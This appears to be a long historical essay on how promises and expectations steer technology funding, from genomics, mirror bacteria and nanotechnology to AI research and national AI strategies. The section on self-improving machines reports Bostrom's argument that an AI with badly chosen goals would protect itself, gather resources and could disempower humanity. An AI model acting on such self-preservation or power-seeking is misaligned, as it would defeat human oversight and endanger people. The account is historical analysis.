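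There is a fairly good case that the investment has since proved worthwhile. Reading a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 by the early 2020s, largely because the project created a demand for faster machines. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus, and about two months later Moderna gave a volunteer the first dose of a vaccine based on it. Genetic evidence also helps companies choose which drugs to develop. Eric Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that a drug was 2.6 times as likely to get from clinical trials to approval if human genetics supported the idea behind it.

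Sickle cell disease is a direct test, because chemists had traced it to an altered protein in 1949 and patients still had no genetic treatment when Joyner and colleagues wrote. Surveys of the whole genome in 2007 and 2008 pointed to a gene that turns off the form of haemoglobin people make before birth. Casgevy, which British and American regulators approved in late 2023, edits patients' own cells to reduce that gene's activity, so that patients make the earlier form again. The treatment involves chemotherapy and has an American list price of $2.2 million, so few patients have received it.

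Joyner, Paneth and Ioannidis therefore judged some of the science too early, but their complaint about money is still partly right. The dates Collins predicted helped justify spending money that might otherwise have gone to public health, and funders rarely checked whether his predictions came true on time.

### Hwang Woo-Suk

South Korea placed its hopes in Hwang Woo-Suk, a scientist who had become famous for cloning animals. In 2005 he announced that his team had made 11 lines of stem cells, each matched to a patient. The government named him the country's first "Supreme Scientist", and the post office had already issued a stamp showing a man rising from a wheelchair. When a television programme questioned how he had obtained human eggs, the public turned against the programme. Advertisers withdrew, and hundreds of women offered to donate eggs.

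In January 2006 Seoul National University concluded that the cell lines did not exist. In the 2006 poll described earlier, most South Koreans still favoured a second chance for Hwang's team, but the question assumed that the team had the technology, so the result doesn't show that people were indifferent to fraud. They may have doubted the investigators or thought that the team had the skill even if the data were fake. Jasanoff and colleagues see hopes for scientific standing and new industries behind the answers, and those hopes did not depend on Hwang.

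Later policy fits this reading. A court convicted Hwang of embezzlement and of breaking the bioethics law in 2009, but the state continued to support stem cell research. In 2011 South Korean regulators approved one of the world's first stem cell medicines, and the government raised its research budget for the field. Other governments were also spending heavily, and California's voters had approved $3 billion for stem cells in 2004, so South Korea's spending doesn't prove that a national vision guided its policy. South Koreans also disagreed about Hwang's work. Women's and civic groups had criticised his egg collection while most politicians were praising him.

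### Asilomar again, and mirror-image bacteria

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the first meeting. The organisers responded to the criticism by inviting social scientists, artists, Indigenous groups, young researchers and people from the poorer countries that had no delegates in 1975. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) reports that the historian Luis Campos told attendees that people remember the first meeting as a model of responsibility, a needless interruption of research, or a self-serving attempt to avoid oversight.

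Participants in the 2025 meeting published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed support from only 10% of those attending. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) compares what the participants committed to at each meeting. In 1975 they promised to restrict their own work, and the NIH could turn that promise into rules, whereas in 2025 they asked other people to act, which left no promise to turn into rules. The wider guest list in 2025 may have made agreement harder, but the 1975 group also had an easier task, because it had one technique to discuss, few laboratories were using it and a funder was ready to act. The 2025 meeting covered five themes but left out some of the most disputed subjects. Cobb, who attended, notes that nobody debated editing human embryos or experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

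One subject at the meeting, mirror bacteria, had already produced something close to the restraint of 1974. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise molecules largely by their shape, as do the viruses and microbes that keep bacteria in check, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium from spreading through people, animals and plants.

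In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards making mirror bacteria, warned in *Science* that nobody should make them unless strong evidence showed them to be safe. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the scientists don't believe anyone is now actively pursuing mirror bacteria, and several American funders have said they will not pay for the work. ECOticias names the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation among these funders and reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells.

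The records on mirror bacteria are unusually clear. The scientists gave up a goal of their own, said why, and could not have embarrassed a rival or won a grant by stopping. They changed what they built because they imagined a disaster that has never happened. But they gave up little. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* cites estimates that the technology is more than ten years away, so nobody had a factory, a product or an army depending on it. No government is known to want a mirror bacterium, whereas in 1946 Stalin would not forgo an atomic bomb for the sake of a safer world.

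There is near-unanimous agreement that mirror life should not be created, but less agreement on the steps that lead to it. Mirror-image molecules could make useful medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, would help chemists produce them. It would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell. Partly for this reason, Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, finds prevention harder than the broad agreement suggests. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders, which could prepare for government action. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, advise American policymakers to begin work on laws and treaties at the same time,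 since these take years, and to treat defences against a released organism as a limited fallback.

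## Studies of whether promises shape technology, since 1993

In the 1990s a group of sociologists, many of them Dutch, began to study how promises affected budgets and research plans in fields where the technology did not work yet. Historians of reactors and rockets, by contrast, start from what people built and work backwards. The sociologists' work became known as the sociology of expectations. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises turn into requirements. Once enough people accept that a technology could do something, engineers and companies come under pressure to make it do that.

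One of van Lente's cases was the worldwide race for high-definition television. In the late 1980s, European governments and electronics companies feared losing the market to Japan and spent a lot of money on their own analogue system. They abandoned it in 1993, after American engineers had moved to digital. It is hard to tell how much of the spending was due to the promise of better television and how much to the fear of Japanese competitors.

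### How a label became a field

Van Lente and his colleague Arie Rip published the best-known case study, *The Rise of Membrane Technology*, in 1998. A membrane is a thin sheet that lets some substances through and blocks others. Engineers were already using membranes to take salt out of seawater, clean the blood of people with kidney failure and filter whey in dairies. People who worked on one of these uses had little reason to see those who worked on the others as colleagues until the phrase "membrane technology" grouped their work together. By the 1980s the Dutch government was funding a national membrane programme.

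Van Lente and Rip explain the change by two processes, one of which is mutual positioning. It begins when someone claims in public that membranes will, for example, cut the energy bills of chemical plants. The claimant also casts chemical companies as future users, equipment makers as future suppliers, and the ministry as having to either back the technology or let other countries get ahead. The companies then have to react, because once the claim has spread, even ignoring membranes looks like a decision that managers may have to defend. Each company that starts a small project also gives its competitors a reason to start one.

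Agenda building follows, as people in these roles discuss obstacles such as membranes that clog or let too little liquid through. Committees turn these problems into research programmes, and scientists apply for money to solve them. The original promise about membranes becomes a list of things that membranes must do, and a scientist who solves one problem can promise to solve the next.

Nobody in this sequence has to believe the original claim. The two firms in the earlier example each had to expect a profit, but a manager who privately doubts membranes may still pay for a project because rivals have one. Ruef and Markard (2005) make the same point about fuel cell companies, which could follow the others without being convinced. Broad promises also outlast narrow ones. *The Future as Practice* (Alvial-Palavicino, 2015) describes how an "umbrella promise" such as clean energy from hydrogen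 draws support from a succession of specific promises.

Van Lente and Rip measured the field's growth by counting entries in an index of publications. With both counts set to 100 at the start, entries on membranes rose to 430 while all entries rose to 177, so membranes' share of the index rose to about 2.4 times its starting level. But the counts don't establish that the label caused this growth. Some scientists may have used newly fashionable terms for work they would have done anyway. Membranes had also improved, since researchers in Los Angeles had made the first practical ones for desalting water around 1960. A stronger test would compare membranes with an equally good separation method that never acquired a label.

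### Moore's law as a timetable

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling every year. He predicted that this would continue for ten more years, taking the number from about 64 to about 65,000. In 1975, by then at Intel, he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. Over a decade, the first rate multiplies the number by 1,024 and the second by 32. Mollick (2006) finds it odd that Moore's law is praised as the industry's one stable measure, given its record as a forecast.

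Moore's law worked better as a target. Making a chip takes hundreds of steps, and different companies supply the machines and materials. The historian Cyrus Mody explains in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore’s Law?* that these companies depend on one another but cannot fully see one another's plans, so they need a shared target. In the early 1990s American chip makers began to write the target down in a "roadmap", which became international at the end of the decade. It listed what each generation of chips would require over about the next 15 years, and its editors marked in red the requirements nobody yet knew how to meet.

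Companies beat the dates, which is good evidence that they took them seriously. The 1994 roadmap projected chips with 0.18-micrometre features in 2001 and 0.13-micrometre features in 2004. Manufacturers reached the first size in 1999 and the second in 2001. A company that knew when its competitors planned to reach a given size had a reason to get there sooner, and the editors set earlier dates in later editions.

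The target also suited Intel particularly well. According to Lécuyer's *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Moore used his law to sell chips and outcompete other manufacturers. Because Intel could keep to the law only if other companies developed the necessary equipment, Moore and his associates promoted it throughout the industry and set up the roadmaps. Moore came to think that the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress", as quoted in van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*.

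Competition explains part of the pace of chip improvement without any role for predictions. Mollick argues that the arrival of foreign, mainly Japanese, manufacturers was critical to sustaining that pace around 1980. Steady exponential progress is also common in other technologies. In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues examined 62 technologies, most of which had no famous law or roadmap, and found that a constant yearly percentage fall in cost described them fairly well. Chips, however, improved much faster than nearly all the others.

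A shared timetable could not overcome technical problems. Intel's 10-nanometre generation was due around 2016 but did not reach volume production until 2019. If I had to put a number on the effect of shared timetables, I would say a few years.

The roadmap probably brought some chip generations forward by about that much, but chips would have kept shrinking without it. Moore's law fits the coordination example unusually well, because each generation was feasible and profitable if the suppliers moved together. Alvial-Palavicino treats it as an extreme case, since few other expectations have the backing of such a well-organised network of companies.

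### Drexler's machines and the nanotechnology budget

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. They would make goods cheap and repair the body's cells, but if they copied themselves without limit they might consume the living world. Selin (2006) puts the book near the beginning of nanotechnology's history, after a 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman about building things on a very small scale.

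Drexler testified in 1992 before a Senate subcommittee led by Al Gore. Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering carbon molecules shaped like soccer balls, later told Drexler that the book had triggered his interest in nanotechnology. In 1999 Smalley urged Congress to fund the field. In January 2000 President Clinton announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative and requested almost $500 million for its first year. Clinton credited Feynman and did not mention Drexler.

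Drexler's self-copying machines had come to embarrass people who wanted money for chemistry and materials science. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *Wired* that such machines could destroy humanity, and supporters of the initiative feared a public backlash like the one against genetically modified food. In 2001 Smalley argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were impossible. To control a chemical reaction, he wrote, a machine would have to hold every atom around the reaction site. Its "fingers" would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go.

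Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers and that the ribosome, which builds proteins in every living cell, works without them. *Chemical & Engineering News* published their exchange on 1 December 2003. Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work in water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon. Drexler said his machines would bring reactive molecules together mechanically, without water. Smalley ended by accusing him of having "scared our children".

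Two days later President Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. The House of Representatives had wanted a study of "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's term. After lobbying by an industry group, Congress asked instead whether molecular self-assembly was feasible. Chemists were already using self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves, as they do in a soap film. The published exchange came too late to affect the wording, since Congress had passed the bill in November, but Smalley had been making his case for two years. In 2006 the National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict what Drexler's kind of manufacturing might achieve, and suggested experiments.

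Official promises stayed about as large as Drexler's. In a December 2004 speech that Joly quotes, a US undersecretary of commerce suggested that nanotechnology might feed the hungry, let the blind see and eliminate pollution, and concluded that trying to halt it would be unethical.

Drexler's vision made the word "nanotechnology" famous and helped to interest some influential people, but other causes could account for much of the field's funding. IBM researchers had moved single atoms in 1989, and government agencies were already paying for research that they could now call nanotechnology. Granqvist and Laurila complain that researchers who study new scientific fields do surprisingly little to examine what non-scientific activity contributes, and Drexler's contribution is harder to measure because he disappeared from the official story. Feynman's contribution is easier to overrate. The anthropologist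 Chris Toumey found that scientists had rarely cited Feynman's 1959 talk before the 1980s, and that inventors of the field's main instruments did not think it had influenced them. People in the field chose him as a respectable founder afterwards, an example of the rewriting of old expectations that Brown and Michael warn about.

### Does money follow attention down?

The consulting firm Gartner has published its "hype cycle" since 1995. The chart shows expectations of a new technology rising quickly to a peak, collapsing into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbing to a plateau as people learn what the technology is good for. Few technologies follow this curve. The investor Michael Mullany went through Gartner's yearly charts in 2016 and found that only a handful of more than 200 technologies had moved along it even roughly as predicted, while more than 50 had appeared for a single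 year. Van Lente and two colleagues compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors in 2013 and found that the shape of the hype varied a lot among them.

Researchers have studied fuel cells most closely. A fuel cell makes electricity from hydrogen or natural gas without burning it, and around 2000 manufacturers promised cellar units that would heat and power a house. Ruef and Markard counted articles in German-language newspapers from 1994 to 2004. Coverage rose steeply from 1997, peaked in 2001 and then collapsed. In the peak year the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* ran 120 articles on fuel cells, compared with 170 on the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, in 1997.

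The promises far exceeded what engineers could deliver. In 2003 the head of the heating company Vaillant said that the units would have to cost about 1,000 euros per kilowatt to compete. At the time they cost between 20,000 and 50,000 euros per kilowatt and lasted about two years, compared with 20 years for ordinary equipment.

Fuel cell activity held up better than press coverage. Conference days on the subject peaked in 2002, a year after the coverage, and then fell only moderately. New public programmes started from 2002, and by 2005 almost every German state had one. In 2006 the federal government began a ten-year programme worth up to 1.4 billion euros, half of it from industry. Ruef and Markard suggest that activity continued partly because programmes take a year or two to plan and then run for a fixed time. People had also given up the dates but not the wider vision of a hydrogen economy.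 However, conference days are only a rough measure of research, and budgets that respond slowly can still fall later. In 2009 the American energy secretary, Steven Chu, proposed ending government funding for hydrogen cars, though Congress restored much of it.

Private investors left sooner. *The Potential and Risks of Technological Hypes* (Bakker and Budde) reports that after a decade of hype the hydrogen community struggled to raise money for research, especially from private sources. Shares in Ballard Power Systems, the best-known fuel cell company, lost more than 90% of their value after 2000, but so did those of many technology companies in the same crash. The Swiss fuel cell pioneer Sulzer Hexis announced its closure in 2005. *Technological hype and disappointment* (2012) concludes that the disappointment mostly hit places where people had not turned high hopes into stable institutions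 and long-term commitments. *Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment* (Konrad, Markard and colleagues, 2012) likewise found that some organisations were more sensitive than others to the change of mood.

Funding can also end suddenly. In the 1990s researchers promised a limitless supply of transplant organs from pigs. Brown interviewed members of the British body that oversaw the work, one of whom recalled that it had seemed "just around the corner". Those hopes had helped to justify some of the most severe experiments on monkeys that British law allowed. The Swiss company Novartis then withdrew its funding from the British firm Imutran, just as reports leaked that negative findings had been concealed. Brown draws on van Lente's explanation that supporters of a troubled technology have to make bigger promises as doubts grow, until they can no longer sustain them. The regulators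 spoke to Brown after the collapse, and hindsight may have made the hype seem more obvious to them. Interest in pig organs later revived, and in 2022 surgeons in Baltimore gave a gene-edited pig heart to a man, who lived for two months afterwards.

### Successes, feedback and missing controls

These researchers, like scholars of sociotechnical imaginaries, have mostly studied technologies that attracted money, so they often know the outcome before they start. For example, a sociologist explaining the growth of membrane technology already knows that it grew. Alvial-Palavicino accepts that researchers can usually trace the effects of expectations only in hindsight, and that most expectations never come true.

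*Failed Technology Futures* (2000), by Frank Geels and Wim Smit, looks at past predictions about transport and communications. Forecasters had often assumed that a new technology would replace an old one, so that people who could work or shop from home would travel less. They overlooked the new activities and journeys that better communications make possible. Brown and Michael conclude from this that predictions often fail because forecasters treat technology as the driving force and society as something that merely adapts.

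Geels and Smit also noticed that promoters make high early promises to attract sponsors and protect budgets. A prediction that proved wrong may still have served that purpose, as it did in high-definition television, so researchers cannot infer that it had no effect. They would need to know whether the money came and whether it would have come without the promise, which a list of failed predictions does not show.

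Causation also runs both ways. Ruef and Markard think that rising press coverage led people to organise conferences, which produced more coverage. Companies choose how much to promise, too. Budde, Alkemade and Hekkert (2015), in *On the relation between communication and innovation activities*, compared hybrid and fuel cell cars using patents, press releases and interviews. They found that companies have a strong incentive to raise expectations when a technology depends on new infrastructure. Hybrid cars could use existing petrol stations, but fuel cell cars needed hydrogen stations that someone else would have to build. Companies may therefore promise more when they need more help from others.

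Counts of press coverage measure what people say in public, which can differ from what they believe. *The revolution is conditional?* (2020) covers people working on fuel cells in five European countries, whose own expectations typically came with conditions about policy and society. An investor who hears those conditions may act differently from one who reads only a headline.

Economists have come closer to a controlled test of whether labels attract money. Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 companies that took internet-style names in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, the companies' shares rose about 74% more than a benchmark predicted, and those with little internet business gained about as much as the others. The new names attracted money, at least during a boom, but the study does not cover what the companies went on to build.

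The best evidence on the direction of research concerns leading scientists more than promises. In a 2019 study, Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose leaders lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field and outsiders published more. The outsiders drew on different earlier work and produced an unusual number of highly cited papers. This fits the idea that a dominant view keeps rivals out, though a leading scientist's death also removes a powerful colleague who may have influenced grants and journals.

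## Visions of AI before ChatGPT, 1955–2022

Artificial intelligence, unlike membrane technology, got its name before it had products to sell. The name came from a grant application in August 1955, in which John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, and three colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a two-month study by ten people. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely "that a machine can be made to simulate it". The four wanted machines that would use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for people, and improve themselves. They thought the group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer.

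McCarthy (1987) recalled that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had insisted on a modest title for a book they edited together, and that many of the papers they received seemed pedestrian. This time, McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" because he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast". The Rockefeller Foundation was cautious. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, McCarthy asked for $13,500 and got $7,500, which the responsible official called a "modest gamble".

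The meeting disappointed McCarthy, who, Hertog reports, had hoped to have a model of a thinking machine nearly ready to program by then. In *The Dartmouth Workshop*, McCarthy attributes this mainly to the participants having their own research agendas and attending at different times. The stars were Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who stayed a few days and presented a program they had developed independently of Dartmouth that proved theorems in logic. McCarthy thought the main result was the idea of AI as a branch of science, which inspired many people to pursue it in their own ways.

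The name "artificial intelligence" united researchers who agreed on little else. Much of their funding came from Licklider's office at ARPA, although thinking machines were not his first aim. The name also encouraged large promises. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's research council that the field had not delivered what it promised, and the council cut its support.

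### Japan's Fifth Generation and the replies to it

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry invited foreign experts to Tokyo to hear about a new kind of computer. The first four generations had used valves, transistors, integrated circuits and then microprocessors. The fifth would reason from stored knowledge, understand speech and translate between languages. The project began in 1982 and relied on two techniques: parallel processing, in which many processors share a job, and logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the machine draws the conclusions.

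The plan alarmed other governments. In the United States, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that Japan might take over the computer industry. Feigenbaum, a leading researcher on expert systems (programs that apply a specialist's rules), had co-founded companies that sold them. American computer firms formed a research consortium in Texas, and in 1984 Congress relaxed antitrust law for joint research.

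The largest response came from the Pentagon. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) proposed spending about $600 million over five years on machines with "human-like, 'intelligent' capabilities for planning and reasoning". DARPA chose three projects to drive the technology's development: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots, and a system to help commanders manage a battle around an aircraft carrier.

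Roland and Shiman (2002) trace the programme's origins in *Strategic Computing*. DARPA commissioned their history, later withdrew its funding and never opened all its files to them, but they found many papers in former employees' attics and garages. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, wanted machine intelligence and pictured the work as a pyramid, with chip-making tools at the bottom and AI at the top. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had to sell the programme, so he tied Kahn's vision to President Reagan's military build-up and to worries in Congress about Japan. The ambition was largely Kahn's own, and the Japanese plan helped to get it funded. The defence budget was growing so fast that DARPA might have won a smaller programme without the Japanese plan.

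The connection was more direct in Britain, where the government asked John Alvey of British Telecom to lead an inquiry into how the country should respond to Japan. The programme that followed took his name. Elektor's *Computers of tomorrow* (1986) gives its budget as £350 million over five years, with £200 million from the government and £150 million from industry. The inquiry had wanted the state to pay 90% of the cost of some projects. Hansard (1983), the record of parliamentary debates, shows that ministers refused because they thought companies that paid so little might not commit themselves. By July 1985 the government had allocated £133 million to 192 projects, according to Hansard (1985).

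Japan's Fifth Generation project did not produce a thinking machine. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts Japan's spending at 54.15 billion yen, about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. In June 1992, the Japanese government offered the project's software free to anyone who wanted it, according to a *New York Times* report reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The computer industry had moved in another direction, but the report credited the project with training hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands.

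The American programme spent an extra $1 billion by 1993, more than twice what Japan spent. In Roland and Shiman's account, software was the weakest part. Expert systems worked when programmers built them for one task, but nobody could turn them into general tools. One such system helped the Army plan the move of a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf in 1990. By 1989 a speech program could recognise a thousand words with 94% accuracy. Parallel computers did far better than planned, and two DARPA-supported machines set speed records in 1991. The managers then dropped the goal of machine intelligence and pursued speed for its own sake.

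Alvey produced few commercial products, and in 1990 the Japanese company Fujitsu bought control of ICL, Britain's main computer maker. But the British computer scientist Philip Treleaven thought Alvey had a large effect on research. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, he recalls that European companies and universities had little to do with one another before 1981, and that Alvey and a similar European programme, ESPRIT, made joint projects normal. He most admired the Japanese plan itself, because writing it had meant gathering the best advice in the world and building a consensus on the future.

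Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) defend the project differently in *Japan's technology policy*, arguing that its purpose was basic research for the whole world and never to make Japanese industry more competitive. The project did publish openly, but a ministry of trade and industry was an odd sponsor for research with that purpose, and they made this defence after the project had disappointed.

The foreign response is good evidence that a vision can lead governments to spend money out of fear. There was no Japanese machine, so American and British officials were acting on what they believed a rival was about to do, as in the race to the Moon.

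### Machines that improve themselves

The Dartmouth proposal had one short paragraph on machines improving themselves. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, worked out the consequences in a 1965 article. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought somebody would probably build one before 2000, and he opened the article by claiming that human survival depended on building it early. By the late 1990s he suspected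 that such a machine would lead to human extinction.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, took up the idea at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards, an event he called the Singularity. He also argued that nobody could prevent it, because every advance in automation is so advantageous that a country banning the work would only ensure that someone else got there first. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized a more optimistic version in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which extended Moore's law and similar trends to predict human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045.

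In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the idea into an argument about danger. An AI with almost any goal would have reasons to protect itself and acquire resources, so a superintelligence with badly chosen goals might disempower or kill everyone. He also made Good's explosion more exact with a simple relation:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort and skill that go into improving it, and R is "recalcitrance", or how hard the next improvement is. Once the AI does most of the work itself, O grows with I. If R stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If R rises in proportion to I, intelligence grows linearly, and if R rises faster than that, growth slows down. An explosion therefore requires improvements to get harder more slowly than the machine gets better, which Good had simply assumed.

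In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) trace this line of writers from Good to Bostrom and object that each treats the outcome as inevitable, which leaves the public little to decide. This criticism fits Vinge and Kurzweil best. Bostrom said only that human-level AI had a sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, and he wrote *Superintelligence* because he thought choices made beforehand would matter.

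### From warnings to companies

In 2000 a young self-taught writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded the Singularity Institute to bring about the intelligence explosion as soon as possible. Within a few years he decided that the explosion would probably be fatal unless someone first worked out how to give an AI the right goals, and the institute turned to that problem. It also ran an annual Singularity Summit, which the investor Peter Thiel helped fund.

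Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the summit in 2010 and met Thiel there. That year they founded DeepMind in London with Mustafa Suleyman, and Thiel's fund became one of its first investors. Legg had come to the subject through one of Kurzweil's earlier books and had written a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence*. In a 2011 interview he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had been alarmed by Yudkowsky's writing, also invested, as did Elon Musk, who said he wanted to keep an eye on AI. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for about £400 million.

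The records for OpenAI are much better, because Musk later sued the company and both sides released old emails. Each side chose what to release, but the emails were written at the time and not for the public. In August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In early 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thanked the head of Yudkowsky's institute, among others, for reading drafts. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

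OpenAI opened that December as a non-profit laboratory. In 2016 Musk told colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and in September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, reminded Musk that they had founded OpenAI to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about risks from AI, promised OpenAI $30 million in 2017, a large share of the roughly $130 million that OpenAI has said its donors gave in total.

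The same papers show ordinary motives. In 2017 Greg Brockman, another founder, asked himself in private notes what would get him to a billion dollars. By OpenAI's account, Musk demanded majority ownership and said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. Sutskever's message was partly a complaint that Musk wanted the kind of control they had set out to deny Google. Fear explains well why they started the laboratory in 2015, but it explains less well why they added a profit-making company in 2019, when OpenAI needed far more money for computers than donors would give.

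Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues to found Anthropic. He has said the group believed that models would keep improving as developers used more computing power, and that someone also had to make them safe. In 2021 they raised $124 million in a round that Tallinn led. Anthropic had a chatbot ready in the summer of 2022 but held it back, it later explained, partly to avoid speeding up the race. It released the chatbot in March 2023, after ChatGPT.

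People who feared AI started, funded or staffed all three companies. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Altman was partly teasing a critic, and Yudkowsky regards the founding of OpenAI as a disaster, but the emails and list of investors support most of Altman's claim.

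The founders' reply, which Altman gave in his email, is that somebody would have built AGI anyway. Suppose a founder puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if his own company builds AGI first, 20% if Google does and zero if nobody does. If he is sure of winning, he should start the company whenever he thinks Google is more than 50% likely to succeed without him. But his company may only start a race with Google. If each side then has an even chance of winning, and haste raises the risks to 15% and 30%, the average risk is 22.5%, which is higher than the 20% risk if Google built it alone. Bostrom had warned in the book they all admired that close rivals would skimp on safety. The belief that nobody can stop AI is also partly self-fulfilling, because each person who acts on it gives others more reason to believe it.

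Much of the history still supports the founders. The advances that made modern AI possible owed little to Good or Bostrom. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students, one of them Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest by running a neural network on graphics chips designed for video games. Google, Facebook and Baidu were soon bidding for such researchers. In 2017 Google engineers working on translation published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Two Google researchers left in 2021 after the company declined to release a chatbot they had built. Their start-up, Character.AI, opened its own chatbot to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT.

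Chatbots would therefore have arrived regardless of who had read *Superintelligence*. The founders who feared AI probably affected when chatbots arrived and which companies built them. DeepMind found backers two or three years before large companies started competing for its kind of researcher, and OpenAI spent heavily on scaling up language models while Google kept its own inside the company. It seems reasonable to guess that the founders brought chatbots forward by one to three years. It is harder to say whether their companies also made AI safer than Google alone would have. Since 2024, the heads of these companies have described their hopes at length in essays.

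### Four governments write their strategies

By then governments had AI visions of their own. In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) compared those of China, the United States, France and Germany. They collected 14 government AI strategy documents, nearly all from 2017 to 2020, that contained at least some policy measures. They read the documents closely, grouped the recurring themes and worked out how the themes fitted together into an argument.

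Governments made nearly the same argument in their national AI strategies. They described AI as a revolution already under way, either without precedent or in line with a glorious national past. They argued that other countries were competing for it, so prosperity and security depended on keeping up. The German high-tech strategy described this competition as the fast beating the slow. They added that the uncertain outcome called for leadership, which the government was ready to provide. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this call for leadership contradicts the claim of a revolution already under way, because leaders can hardly steer something that nobody can influence.

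Governments described different futures for AI. Germany wanted AI for its factories, within ethical limits drawn from its constitution. President Macron of France spoke of Descartes and presented AI as a humanist project for health care and clean transport. The Trump administration promised to remove barriers so that American workers and companies could flourish. The Chinese plan of July 2017 described an "all-encompassing and ubiquitous intelligent environment" in which the state could sense changes in the public's mood and act early to keep order.

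Bareis and Katzenbach conclude that governments help to bring these futures about by committing massive resources to them, and that this could lead to lock-in. Their method cannot establish that, since they studied the wording of the documents and did not track spending. Strategy papers are written to justify a policy, so they would all be expected to call it necessary. The national differences also match what each government was already doing in other fields. Government funding was also modest next to private spending. Germany promised about 3 billion euros up to 2025, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent about $21 billion on research and development in 2018 alone, though not all of it on AI.

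The order of events suggests that influence also ran in the other direction. China published its plan two months after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at the board game Go, and competition between the two countries soon became a reason for policy in itself.

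## Rivalry, catastrophe and AI law, 2021–2026

American arguments about AI law since 2021 have drawn on two shared visions. In one, the United States is racing China for a technology that will decide which country leads the world. In the other, AI escapes human control and kills huge numbers of people, perhaps everyone. Many officials partly believe both, and people have used both to argue for and against regulation.

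### Who brought the race to Washington

China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 alarmed American officials, and the next year Congress set up a National Security Commission on AI. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not ready to compete with China. It wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and called for tighter export controls on chipmaking machines.

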